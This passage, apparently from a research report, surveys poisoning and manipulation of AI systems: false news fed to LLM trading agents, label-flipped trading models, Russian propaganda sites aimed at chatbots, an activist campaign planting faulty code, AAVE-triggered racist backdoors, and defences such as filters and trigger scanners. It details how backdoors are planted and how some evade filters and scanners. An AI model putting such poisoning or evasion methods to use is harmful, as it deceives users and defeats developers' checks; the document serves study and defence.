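GPT-5 came out in 2025, and the other two models are older. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested newer models, which were not consistently safer. Wang and Saxena gave each model 300 shares and an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash always sold. When Luna read the reworded Associated Press tweet and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, it held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and its responses usually included a remark that the item needed confirmation. But all three models sold every time they read a version of a fake press release that had caused a real crash in 2000.

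*Fake News, Real Crashes* replayed historical prices, which the agent's orders could not affect, so the experiment could not produce a crash. The attacker controlled the orders, but whether the victim lost money depended on how prices moved afterwards. One false item made almost no difference to the value of the agent's account. Repeated false good news over two months left the victims $1,309 better off on average, on an initial $10,000, because most of the shares they bought rose. Repeated bad news cost them $309.

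Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways a human reader would not see, such as replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets or adding hidden text. Their target was a trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's rating of the news. According to Wang and Saxena's summary, altering one day's headlines lowered the system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points, the worst result among nine language models. The size of the loss depends on the trading rules around the model as well as on the model itself.

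Those surrounding rules can also protect a system. *TradeTrap* (2025) fed false news to two kinds of agent and reported the Calmar ratio, the annual return divided by the largest fall from a peak. Adding false news to genuine news lowered the ratio from 59.9 to 17.6 for an agent free to adapt its strategy. A more rule-bound agent scored 99.8 with the false news. Manipulated stories still influenced that agent's decisions, so the paper attributes the result to structural limits on what it could do. In principle, such limits would also restrain an agent whose bias came from pretraining.

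An attacker can also manipulate price data instead of news. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) showed that small changes to the stream of price data can mislead trading algorithms. This attack requires control of the data feed, which is much more access than someone posting on the web has.

### Flipping a tenth of the labels

The best-known poisoning experiment on a trading model also needed inside access. *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022) trained a small neural network on Google's daily share price from 2006 to 2014. The network used 30 days of price changes to predict whether to buy or sell, where the right choice depended on the price two weeks later.

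The researchers used a trading simulation to find the least profitable 10 per cent of the training examples, swapped "buy" and "sell" in those, and trained a new network. On later prices, the clean network made a simulated profit of $2,748 and the poisoned one lost $915. The poisoned network was only slightly less accurate, so a developer who checked accuracy alone could have missed the damage.

Zeng and colleagues describe this as an increase in losses of more than 130 per cent. But the clean network had made a profit, and it was the profit that fell by about 133 per cent:

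$$\frac{2{,}748 - (-915)}{2{,}748} \approx 1.33$$

The result comes from comparing one clean network with one poisoned network on one company's shares, so a few large trades could account for much of the difference. Zeng and colleagues also describe an experiment on insurance claims, in which flipping 5 per cent of the labels at random cut the share of frauds detected from 88 to 47 per cent.

Both percentages are enormous next to those in pretraining experiments:

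| Experiment | Poisoned share | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price network (Gallagher and colleagues) | 10% of labels | Simulated profit became a loss |
| Insurance-fraud detector (described by Zeng and colleagues) | 5% of labels | Detected about half as many frauds |
| Gibberish backdoor (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.001% of tokens | Survived SFT and DPO |
| 13B model (Souly and colleagues) | 0.00016% of tokens | Gibberish when the trigger appeared |

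In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) also taught a model a secret response to a secret prompt by poisoning less than 0.005 per cent of its pretraining tokens. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text.

Gallagher and colleagues flipped roughly 220 labels, because nine years of daily prices give only about 2,200 examples. That number is close to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study, so the gap in the proportion of poisoned data doesn't mean that financial models are thousands of times harder to poison. The tasks are also different, because about 2,000 correct labels contradict the flipped ones, while almost nothing in the training data contradicts a rare trigger. In this respect, a planted opinion about a well-known company would be more like the flipped labels.

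### How many agents it takes to move a price

False text can move prices. In April 2013, the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes of the false Associated Press tweet, as Wang and Saxena recount in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. Prices recovered within minutes, once the agency disowned the tweet. The fake press release about Emulex in 2000 wiped out $2.2 billion of the company's market value in 16 minutes.

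In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena simulated a market to find out how many AI agents it would take to cause such a fall. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each, made a decision every four minutes, and bought or sold with the probabilities measured for one of the three language models. They then gave nearly all the agents the headline about an accounting investigation, and counted a fall of at least 5 per cent as a flash crash.

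With 100 agents based on DeepSeek, the simulated market crashed in 2 per cent of runs. This rose to 30 per cent with 150 agents, 92 per cent with 200, and 100 per cent with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results. Two hundred agents together held only $6 million of shares, but the simulated market was about as deep as that of a thinly traded stock. The same orders would hardly move the share price of a large company.

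The crash also depended on the agents selling within minutes of each other. Other traders in the simulation bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price was below $100. If agents sell steadily at $r$ shares a second, the price should therefore fall until the purchases match the sales:

$$\text{fall in dollars} \approx \frac{r}{80}$$

This agrees well with the researchers' own test of selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and in the simulation the price fell by 2.6 per cent. Four hundred agents together hold the same number of shares, and when they all reacted to the headline within about four minutes, the price fell by around 9.6 per cent. For the same shares sold evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours, the formula gives a fall of about six cents.

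A headline prompts investors to sell at the same time, whereas a bias in a model's parameters would affect each analysis whenever an investor happened to ask for one. Unlike real investors, the simulated buyers know what the share is really worth, so a slow bias could distort a real price for longer than the simulation implies.

The strength of the bias matters too. If the 2.6 points that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model carried over directly to trades, about 10 of 400 agents would change their decision, far too few for a crash in this market. A backdoor that worked in half of single attempts, like Hu and colleagues' strongest, would change about 200. But that backdoor made the model run a command, and nobody has shown that an equally reliable one can be planted to make a model sell a particular share.

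### Reliance on the same few models

Poisoned pretraining data could affect many firms at once if they build on the same model. One planted page could also end up in several developers' corpora, since many developers draw on Common Crawl.

Even unpoisoned models tend to make similar predictions. Wang and Saxena cite one study in which eight language models' predictions of share prices moved together, and another in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. In their own experiments, though, the models sometimes differed sharply. After a false tweet about the drug company Eli Lilly, Gemini sold in 97 per cent of decisions, DeepSeek in 25 per cent and Luna in none. Firms also add their own instructions, data and limits, which should make their trades less alike.

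The number of automated investors is growing quickly. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI trading agents by September 2026. That is far more than the few hundred in the simulation, but the Robinhood accounts hold different shares and use different models.

Public authorities have begun to worry about AI agents acting together. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents at brokers. These concerns would apply to a poisoned model that many firms used, but Wang and Saxena report no official warning about poisoned pretraining data.

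### Human checks, second sources and trading halts

In 2013, a trader who doubted the tweet had a few minutes to check it. When an agent places its own orders, traders don't get that chance. An analyst who reads the model's work can check a dramatic false claim fairly easily, but a slightly too favourable assessment of a company is harder to catch because it may contain no false statement.

Comparing news sources works well against false news. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, requiring a second source before acting reduced the price fall after a false headline from about 9.6 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A second source would do little against a poisoned model, which could misjudge a true report that every source confirms. Checking the model's output against that of a model with different training data would be more useful, although a firm may not know what either model was trained on.

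Dividing the work among several agents has the same weakness. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the attack's success rate fell from 75 to 9 per cent when three analysts reported to an aggregator, which then advised a trader. All those roles used the same model. That doesn't matter when the falsehood comes from outside, but if the model itself were poisoned, every role would have the same bias.

Trading halts respond to prices, so they work whatever the cause of the selling, if they start in time. American exchanges pause trading in a large stock if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. In 300 runs of the simulation with the false headline, this pause never started, because the average fell along with the price. A faster automatic freeze on the agents' orders limited the fall to 1.1 per cent. Ordinary stop-loss orders, which sell a share when its price drops to a set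 level, made the falls much worse. Each sale triggered others, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks.

None of these measures would reliably stop a small, lasting bias, which might never cause a sudden fall. The attacker's main difficulty is profiting from such a bias. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes how the people behind a false report about Farmland Partners, an American property company, bet on a fall in its share price before publishing, which they could do because they controlled the date. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, simulated a trading program that also controlled the timing, because it could write social media posts and trade at the same time. The program learned to slant its posts to increase its profit.

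Someone who poisons pretraining data cannot choose when investors start using a biased model, and holding a bet against a share for a year or more is expensive and risky. The attacker could wait for a new model and test it for the bias before buying or selling. But by then the price might already reflect the bias, or investors might move to another model before the bias had much effect.

A backdoor would solve the timing problem, because the attacker could publish the trigger on a chosen day. The text containing the trigger could even be true, so fact-checking would not expose it. But the attacker would still have to get that text into the agents' news feeds, and anyone who can do that can already change most of a simple agent's decisions with an invented story.

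## Public safety: propaganda, deliberate sabotage and biased answers

People have already tried to influence AI models by publishing text in bulk. Researchers accuse a pro-Russian network of websites of doing this to spread propaganda, and activists openly do it to damage the models. Chatbots sometimes repeat the propaganda, but it is much less clear that they learned it in training.

### The Pravda network

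The Pravda network takes its name from the Russian word for "truth". CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, and describes several hundred sites that pass on material from Russian news outlets, social media and Telegram channels. Viginum, a French watchdog, exposed the network in February 2024. The sites published about 3.6 million articles that year, yet most of their pages had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. This small readership is the main reason to suspect the operators are writing for machines, though the machines could be ordinary search engines.

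There is better evidence that Russian propagandists want to influence AI. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises Bloomberg's report on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under American, British and EU sanctions. One plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages and regular edits to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms. Some of the documents are proposals, which show what the agency wanted to do but not whether it worked.

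### NewsGuard's audit and the reply to it

Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. For their audit, published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Russian network had spread since April 2022. It asked each chatbot about each claim in three styles, which produced 450 answers. United24 Media reports that all ten chatbots repeated some of the disinformation. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5 per cent of answers repeated a false claim, 48.2 per cent identified it as disinformation and 18.2 per cent were inconclusive.

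NewsGuard wrote in its summary that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests web search more than training. A caption in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Newport and Jankowicz, 2025) goes further and describes the network as "internally corrupting" language models, but the audit does not show that.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less repetition of false claims. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used it to support the false claim.

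The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search returns whatever exists. Three of their questions were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to those cited Pravda. All 34 citations came from answers to the ten narrower questions.

The results differed widely between chatbots. Copilot accounted for 28 of the 34 citations and cited Pravda in 35 per cent of its answers to the narrower questions. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited it, but Gemini confirmed the most false claims, 14 of the 21. It could have relied on other websites or its training data, or guessed, and the study's results don't show which.

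Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using some that were designed to evade safety filters. Both objections are serious, since such prompts would raise the rate of false answers well above what ordinary users see. They also say NewsGuard mixed up claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation. This is hard to reconcile with the published result, which counts the two separately.

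Their argument against training as the cause has a weakness. They reason that if the network had influenced the models' training data, citations would appear across all kinds of questions. But planted text should have the most effect on narrow subjects, where little else in the corpus contradicts it, so both explanations predict citations concentrated on those subjects. An attacker could also deliberately target data voids. The researchers acknowledge this but consider it unlikely, because the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material without concentrating on neglected subjects.

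### Later audits

The audits since then have produced very different figures, mostly because they asked different questions and counted different things.

| Audit | Answers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 from 10 chatbots | Repeating a false claim | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 416 from 4 chatbots | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 from 5 models | Supporting or amplifying a claim | About one in six |
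| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 256 from 2 models | Repeating a claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |

InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos, a think tank, tested language models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, not the Pravda network. Yevgeny Prigozhin set up the foundation, which is now under EU sanctions. 31 per cent of the answers used the foundation's narratives without mentioning where they came from.

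The 70 per cent in the last row comes from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Many of the answers that repeated a claim also warned the user about it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers, and Mistral did so in about 34 per cent.

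None of these audits systematically separates what a model learned in training from what it found on the web, but in one case the source can be inferred from the date. In July 2026, Russian state media reported that Russian forces had taken the village of Volnoye, which according to GDI had not happened. Mistral repeated the claim as fact in August. That was too soon for the model to have learned it in training, so it must have come from a web search. When GDI asked Mistral the same question eight times, the answers ranged from "no evidence" to plain confirmation.

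Counting citations is an unreliable way to trace a claim. Claude searched the web in two ways, and only one produced citations, so GDI had to read the answers to find which sources Claude had used. GDI also tried to block 191 sites from Claude's search results. The sites almost disappeared, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34). The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but if the result holds up, other websites may have carried the same claims, or the model may already have learned some of them.

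Differences between a model's answers in different languages don't prove that someone planted text in its training data. 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* describes an audit in which Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative, asked six models about seven false narratives in three languages. DeepSeek-V3 supported Russian propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers (29 per cent) and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. Alice, a model from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin narratives in six of its seven Russian answers (86 per cent). It also once wrote a truthful answer about the massacre in Bucha and then replaced it with a refusal, which suggests that Yandex filters the output.

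*Friend or Foe?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of training, because it tested open models, which have no web search unless someone adds it. A model adapted for Ukrainian was the least resistant to Russian disinformation in Russian, and one adapted for Russian rejected it most strongly. The paper attributes this to the make-up of the training text, the languages it covered and the format of the prompts. Training evidently matters a great deal, but nothing in the result suggests that an attacker caused the difference.

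### Pravda articles in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found large numbers of the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl, the archive from which many developers take their data. Researchers could not properly test whether a model had memorised the articles, because most of them are newer than the training data of the large open model they considered, Llama 3.1 405B, which ends in December 2023.

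The Pravda network publishes enough text to matter. If its articles average 500 tokens, the 3.6 million from 2024 contain 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.03 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. That is 30 times the share with which Graf and colleagues shifted a model's preference between two companies before fine-tuning. But the articles are spread across many stories and languages, and a developer's filters would remove some of them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the network's sites from their data.

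Some coverage uses the 250-document study to make the threat sound proven. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* states that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. But Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish in response to a rare trigger, and did not test whether the attack works for false claims that accurate reporting contradicts.

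### Poison Fountain and the activists

The organisers of Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, write on its website, "We want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to Futurism. They believe that AI threatens humanity and that regulation cannot stop it. They ask website owners to add hidden links that lead AI crawlers to faulty material, including computer code with logic errors. An anonymous organiser told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major American AI companies, but outsiders cannot easily check this claim.

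Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which relays The Register's report, says the 250-document study inspired the campaign by showing that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". This misreads the study, in which Souly and colleagues planted backdoors rather than trying to make models worse in general.

To make a model worse at programming in general, the activists would probably need to supply a substantial share of the training data, even as the corpus grew, because faulty code without a trigger has to compete with all the working code. Models also already learn to write useful code from real programs, which contain plenty of bugs.

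When the campaign began, Futurism noted that nobody knew how many sites would join or whether AI companies could easily remove the material. No one has yet measured an effect on a model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced similar material into Common Crawl but did not train a model on it.

If the campaign worked, it might harm large AI companies less than others. They can pay for licensed data and run extensive tests, while a university that builds a model from public corpora has fewer ways to protect itself. A programmer who trusted a faulty suggestion could pass the error on to customers who had never heard of the campaign. 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’* makes a similar point about everyone who relies on AI for search, summaries or automation.

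Others defend data poisoning as a form of protest. An essay from The Conversation, posted on SoylentNews as *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, compares it with sabotage by workers fighting for their rights, and notes that it may break American or British computer misuse laws. The comparison is more persuasive for tools such as Nightshade, which artists use to alter their own pictures to make them less useful for training. A developer can avoid that harm by not training on the pictures, whereas faulty code that looks genuine can harm people who had no part in the dispute.

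### A dialect as the trigger

Poisoning could also make a model treat some people worse than others. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, as the trigger for a backdoor. A user who normally writes in AAVE would set off the backdoor without meaning to, and a tester who wrote only in standard English could miss it.

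The researchers poisoned the instruction-tuning data, not the pretraining data. They fine-tuned two finished Llama 3.2 models from Meta, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on ordinary instructions and answers plus a small number of prompts in AAVE paired with replies that expressed racist stereotypes. They then gave the models the same prompts in AAVE and in standard American English, and scored the replies with Detoxify, a program that rates how toxic a text is.

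| Poisoned examples | Share of training data | 1B, AAVE | 1B, standard | 3B, AAVE | 3B, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 | 1% | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 5% | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 0.33% | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.66% | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 1.31% | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

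The last three rows used about 15,000 clean examples and the others about 4,000.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that even minimal poisoning significantly increases toxicity for AAVE, that standard English is comparatively unaffected and that the larger model is more susceptible. The table only partly supports these conclusions. At 5 per cent poisoning, both models became much more toxic towards AAVE. But in four of the six poisoned settings, the 3B model was less toxic towards AAVE than it had been without poison. Each model had the higher AAVE score in three of the six settings. These inconsistent results may well reflect chance differences between training runs, and the table gives no measure of that variation.

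The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge whether the replies reflected stereotypes. It found stereotypes in 72 per cent of the 3B model's replies to AAVE at the 5 per cent rate. This method catches biased answers that contain no offensive words, which Detoxify tends to miss. But in a further test on Mistral-7B, GPT-4o found stereotypes in 36 per cent of replies both after four poisoned examples and after 200. The results include no unpoisoned version of that model, so 36 per cent may be the rate GPT-4o would find without any poisoning.

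The poisoned Llama models also produced racial slurs that did not appear in the poisoned data. Abbas and colleagues think the poison weakened the models' safety training. But they also cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data removed safeguards, so testing their explanation would require a comparison with a model fine-tuned on the same clean examples without the poison.

### Emergencies, public services and essential software

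To mislead people who ask a chatbot what to do during a chemical leak, an attacker would have to corrupt the model's general advice, for instance on when to stay indoors. Text planted in pretraining data cannot describe a leak that has not happened yet. The false advice would also have to compete with official guidance in the corpus and then last through post-training. The vaccine study comes closest to testing this, but its models had no post-training and its tests included no emergency questions.

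A false web page is a more immediate danger. Reliable reports may be scarce early in an emergency, which creates a temporary data void. GDI's results suggest that a chatbot could then repeat a false report within hours.

For an attack to succeed, a biased tool used by the police or a benefits office would have to treat one group worse often enough to matter, but subtly enough that staff didn't notice. Abbas and colleagues studied a similar bias in free-form answers, but did not test whether it affected decisions in a real application. An attacker who planted the bias in pretraining would also have to outweigh ordinary text in the targeted dialect, and the bias would have to survive training meant to prevent racist answers. Models can also be biased without any attack, as the 3B model was when it scored 5.30 for AAVE and 0.80 for standard English before it was poisoned. An auditor who found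 unequal treatment would therefore have little reason to suspect poisoning, even if the finding was a good reason to stop using the tool.

One fear is that a poisoned model will write code with a hidden flaw for essential systems such as power grids and hospitals. The flaw would have to suit the program, get past reviewers and tests, and remain in the finished software. Bowen and colleagues planted their insecure-code backdoor through fine-tuning data, while Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data but taught agents only a fixed command. Neither team planted subtle flaws through pretraining and checked whether they reached working software.

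The fixed command may be the more realistic danger for an operator that lets AI agents work on its computers. An attacker could in principle target a particular operator by using its company name as the trigger, although 250 documents were not enough in Hu and colleagues' tests.

### Whether poisoned pretraining data has harmed anyone

None of the audits, campaigns or experiments described here is a confirmed case of poisoned pretraining data harming someone. The Pravda network comes closest to a recorded incident, and the AI Incident Database includes a report on NewsGuard's audit. That report covers false answers to testers' questions, but it does not identify anyone who was harmed or show that the answers came from training.

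The lack of a confirmed case offers limited reassurance, because such harm would be hard to recognise. To prove that planted text caused an injury, an investigator would have to find the text in the training corpus and show that the model would have answered differently without it. Only the developer has the data needed to attempt this for most commercial models.

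## Which defences would have caught these attacks

Most of the poisoning experiments put the malicious documents straight into the corpus, so they don't show whether a developer's data checks would have stopped the attack. Several do measure how further training on clean data affects the attack. The tools that search a finished model for hidden triggers come from separate research on backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

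### Where the text came from

A hash check, which compares a file with its recorded fingerprint, would have stopped the attack on image datasets in which an attacker buys lapsed domains and replaces the images they host. It can't stop a malicious comment or Wikipedia edit that was already on the page when the crawler arrived, because the recorded hash is then that of the poisoned version. The pretraining attacks on language models all assume that the text was poisoned before it was crawled, so a hash check would have caught none of them.

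Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. Developers can do this only to a limited extent, since Common Crawl supplies nearly all the documents in the open corpora. A narrower measure, stripping out comment sections, would have defeated Graf and colleagues' attack, but it would also remove genuine discussion and would not affect an attacker who owns a website. Developers can also block particular sites, as the makers of the multilingual model TildeOpen did with the Pravda network, but only after somebody has identified them.

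Deduplication would have removed most of the poison from Zhang and colleagues' belief attack, which relied on heavy repetition. Graf and colleagues' version also relied on repetition, and even at the lowest dose its largest model must have been trained on each planted question and answer roughly 260 times. Deduplication would have had little effect on the attack that used 250 gibberish documents, which each contained different random tokens, or on Hu and colleagues' attack, which used documents that varied in topic and style.

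### How much a filter has to catch

Suppose $N$ poisoned documents reach a filter and $k$ are enough for the attack. The filter has to let through fewer than $k$, so its recall $r$, the share it catches, must satisfy

$$r > 1 - \frac{k}{N}$$

| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Recall needed to leave fewer than 250 | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | more than 75% | 90% |
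| 10,000 | more than 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.75% | 99.9% |

The last column is the safer target, because Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 documents, which failed, and 250.

Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. This is right for a simple gibberish backdoor if tens of thousands of the attacker's documents reach the filter, but the paper's own attack looks easier to weaken. A filter that caught 90 per cent of the roughly 500,000 poisoned documents in the main experiment would have left 50,000. With 50,000, the one 4B agent tested almost never responded to the rare trigger, although a 1.7B agent responded to it in about a fifth of prompts.

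The documents in one attack tend to resemble each other, so a filter that misses one will probably miss most of the rest. Recall is an average, so a filter with 95 per cent recall on a mixed collection of known attacks could still miss almost every document in a new one.

False alarms matter less here than in the knowledge-graph check on medical answers. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents, and a filter that wrongly removes 1 per cent of them discards 2.6 million. Developers already discard most of what they crawl, so they can tolerate that loss. But 2.6 million documents are too many to check by hand, so the filter could protect the model without revealing that anyone had attacked it.

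### Filters that look for odd text

The 250 gibberish documents should be easy to filter out, because each contained hundreds of random tokens. Nobody appears to have run a quality filter on them. However, Graf and colleagues' rewriting test removed nearly all of a similar kind of gibberish.

Triggers made of ordinary words are much harder to spot. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, tested several scanners on backdoor triggers. A gibberish detector caught a trigger made of lookalike letters 70 per cent of the time, but it almost never caught triggers made by inserting words. Two classifiers designed to spot injected instructions caught almost nothing. Hu and colleagues' documents are more like the inserted words than the lookalike letters, because they are fluent technical prose and one version has only a plausible file path as its trigger.

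*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that a developer cannot filter out even after learning exactly how the attacker placed it. The attack adapts subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up that model's traits, even when the text has no visible connection to those traits. The attack poisons fine-tuning data, so someone who can only publish web pages would need another method.

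### A response that never appears in the corpus

A developer worried about a particular behaviour could search the corpus for examples of it, such as commands that download and run remote code. *Winter Soldier* shows that this search can miss poisoned documents. In it, Bouaziz and colleagues taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, using passages that contained neither. Their aim was to let publishers prove that a company had trained on their data.

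The secret prompt was 256 random tokens long, and the response was one to ten tokens long. The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, usually with 0.003 per cent of the training data poisoned. They gave each model the prompt and checked whether the right tokens were among its 20 most probable predictions. Guessing would succeed about once in 2,500 tries. For a five-token response, the smallest model got 20 per cent of the tokens right by this measure, the middle one 80 per cent and the largest 100 per cent. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of clean text changed none of these figures.

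The researchers also observed that reaching a critical amount of poison seemed to matter more than the poison's share of the corpus, which agrees with the 250-document study.

A developer who filters a corpus by searching for a dangerous response can find nothing and still train a model that learns to give it. An investigator who later noticed the response could not trace it to its source by searching for the same words either.

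But the method is still limited as an attack. A token counted as learned even if the model ranked it twentieth, so the model might never write it. The fine-tuning data came from the same kind of text as the pretraining data, not from conversations. The attacker also has to train a similar model first. When the 360M model used a different tokeniser from the attacker's, it got 59 per cent of the tokens right.

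The poison in *Winter Soldier* was also easy to spot because it read like a jumble of words. Bouaziz and colleagues report that a quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every sample as low quality. They say a perplexity filter would work too, but the average perplexity they report, 8.6, would be normal for ordinary prose. That figure may be a natural logarithm, in which case the perplexity was about 5,400. The attack therefore evades searches for specific content but not filters for bad writing. The paper leaves the design of less conspicuous poison to future work.

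### More training on clean data

Training on clean data weakened the bias towards one company, but it did not significantly reduce the vaccine misinformation and left the agents' backdoor in place. Simulated alignment worked against the German backdoor because it specifically targeted that behaviour.

Some methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One is adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well on inputs that have made it misbehave. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. A variant that disturbs the model's internal values instead of its input removed backdoors more successfully, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

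In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to remove backdoors by cutting out parts of the model. Removing half of the attention heads, which relate the words in a text to each other, lowered the success rate of a backdoor that makes the model give harmful answers from about 21 to 10 per cent. But the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a broad knowledge test, which is more than most developers would accept. A backdoor that makes the model give negative answers was harder to remove. It succeeded more often than before when 90 per cent of the parts or weights were gone, even though the models then scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

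### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on a tendency of models to memorise the examples that planted their backdoor, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and records what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
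2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into short candidates and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts.
4. It ranks the candidates by how strongly they change the model's behaviour. A real trigger tends to draw attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output less varied and produce a different answer from usual.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

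*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models.

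Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner has a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. The false-alarm rate matters when scanning a large public collection of models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean that more than nine in ten alerts were wrong.

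Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that its scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model that is only available as an online service. The paper also recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

Other researchers have found further limits. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a published scanner, apparently Microsoft's, since it uses the same number of settings, on 18 poisoned models that misbehaved on a particular task. The models had no trigger string for the scanner to find, though it did draw out the poisoned behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with it. That test used a single sampling setting and 30 tokens per output, so it was not a full trial of the scanner, but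 it suggests that models do not always reproduce memorised poison when sampled.

It is less certain whether the scanner would work on models poisoned during pretraining, because Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning. A model may memorize a few hundred documents among billions less strongly than poisoned examples in a small fine-tuning set. The opening markers of a chat should also draw out memorized chats more readily than memorized technical prose, which worked best as poison for Hu and colleagues. However, the scanner works best on fixed outputs, such as the command that Hu and colleagues' agents learned.

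Hughes and colleagues gave the defender more information: which behaviour to look for, such as harmful answers, but not the trigger. They fine-tuned backdoors into about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens as candidates on around 150 prompts. The real trigger set off the behaviour more often than any other candidate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

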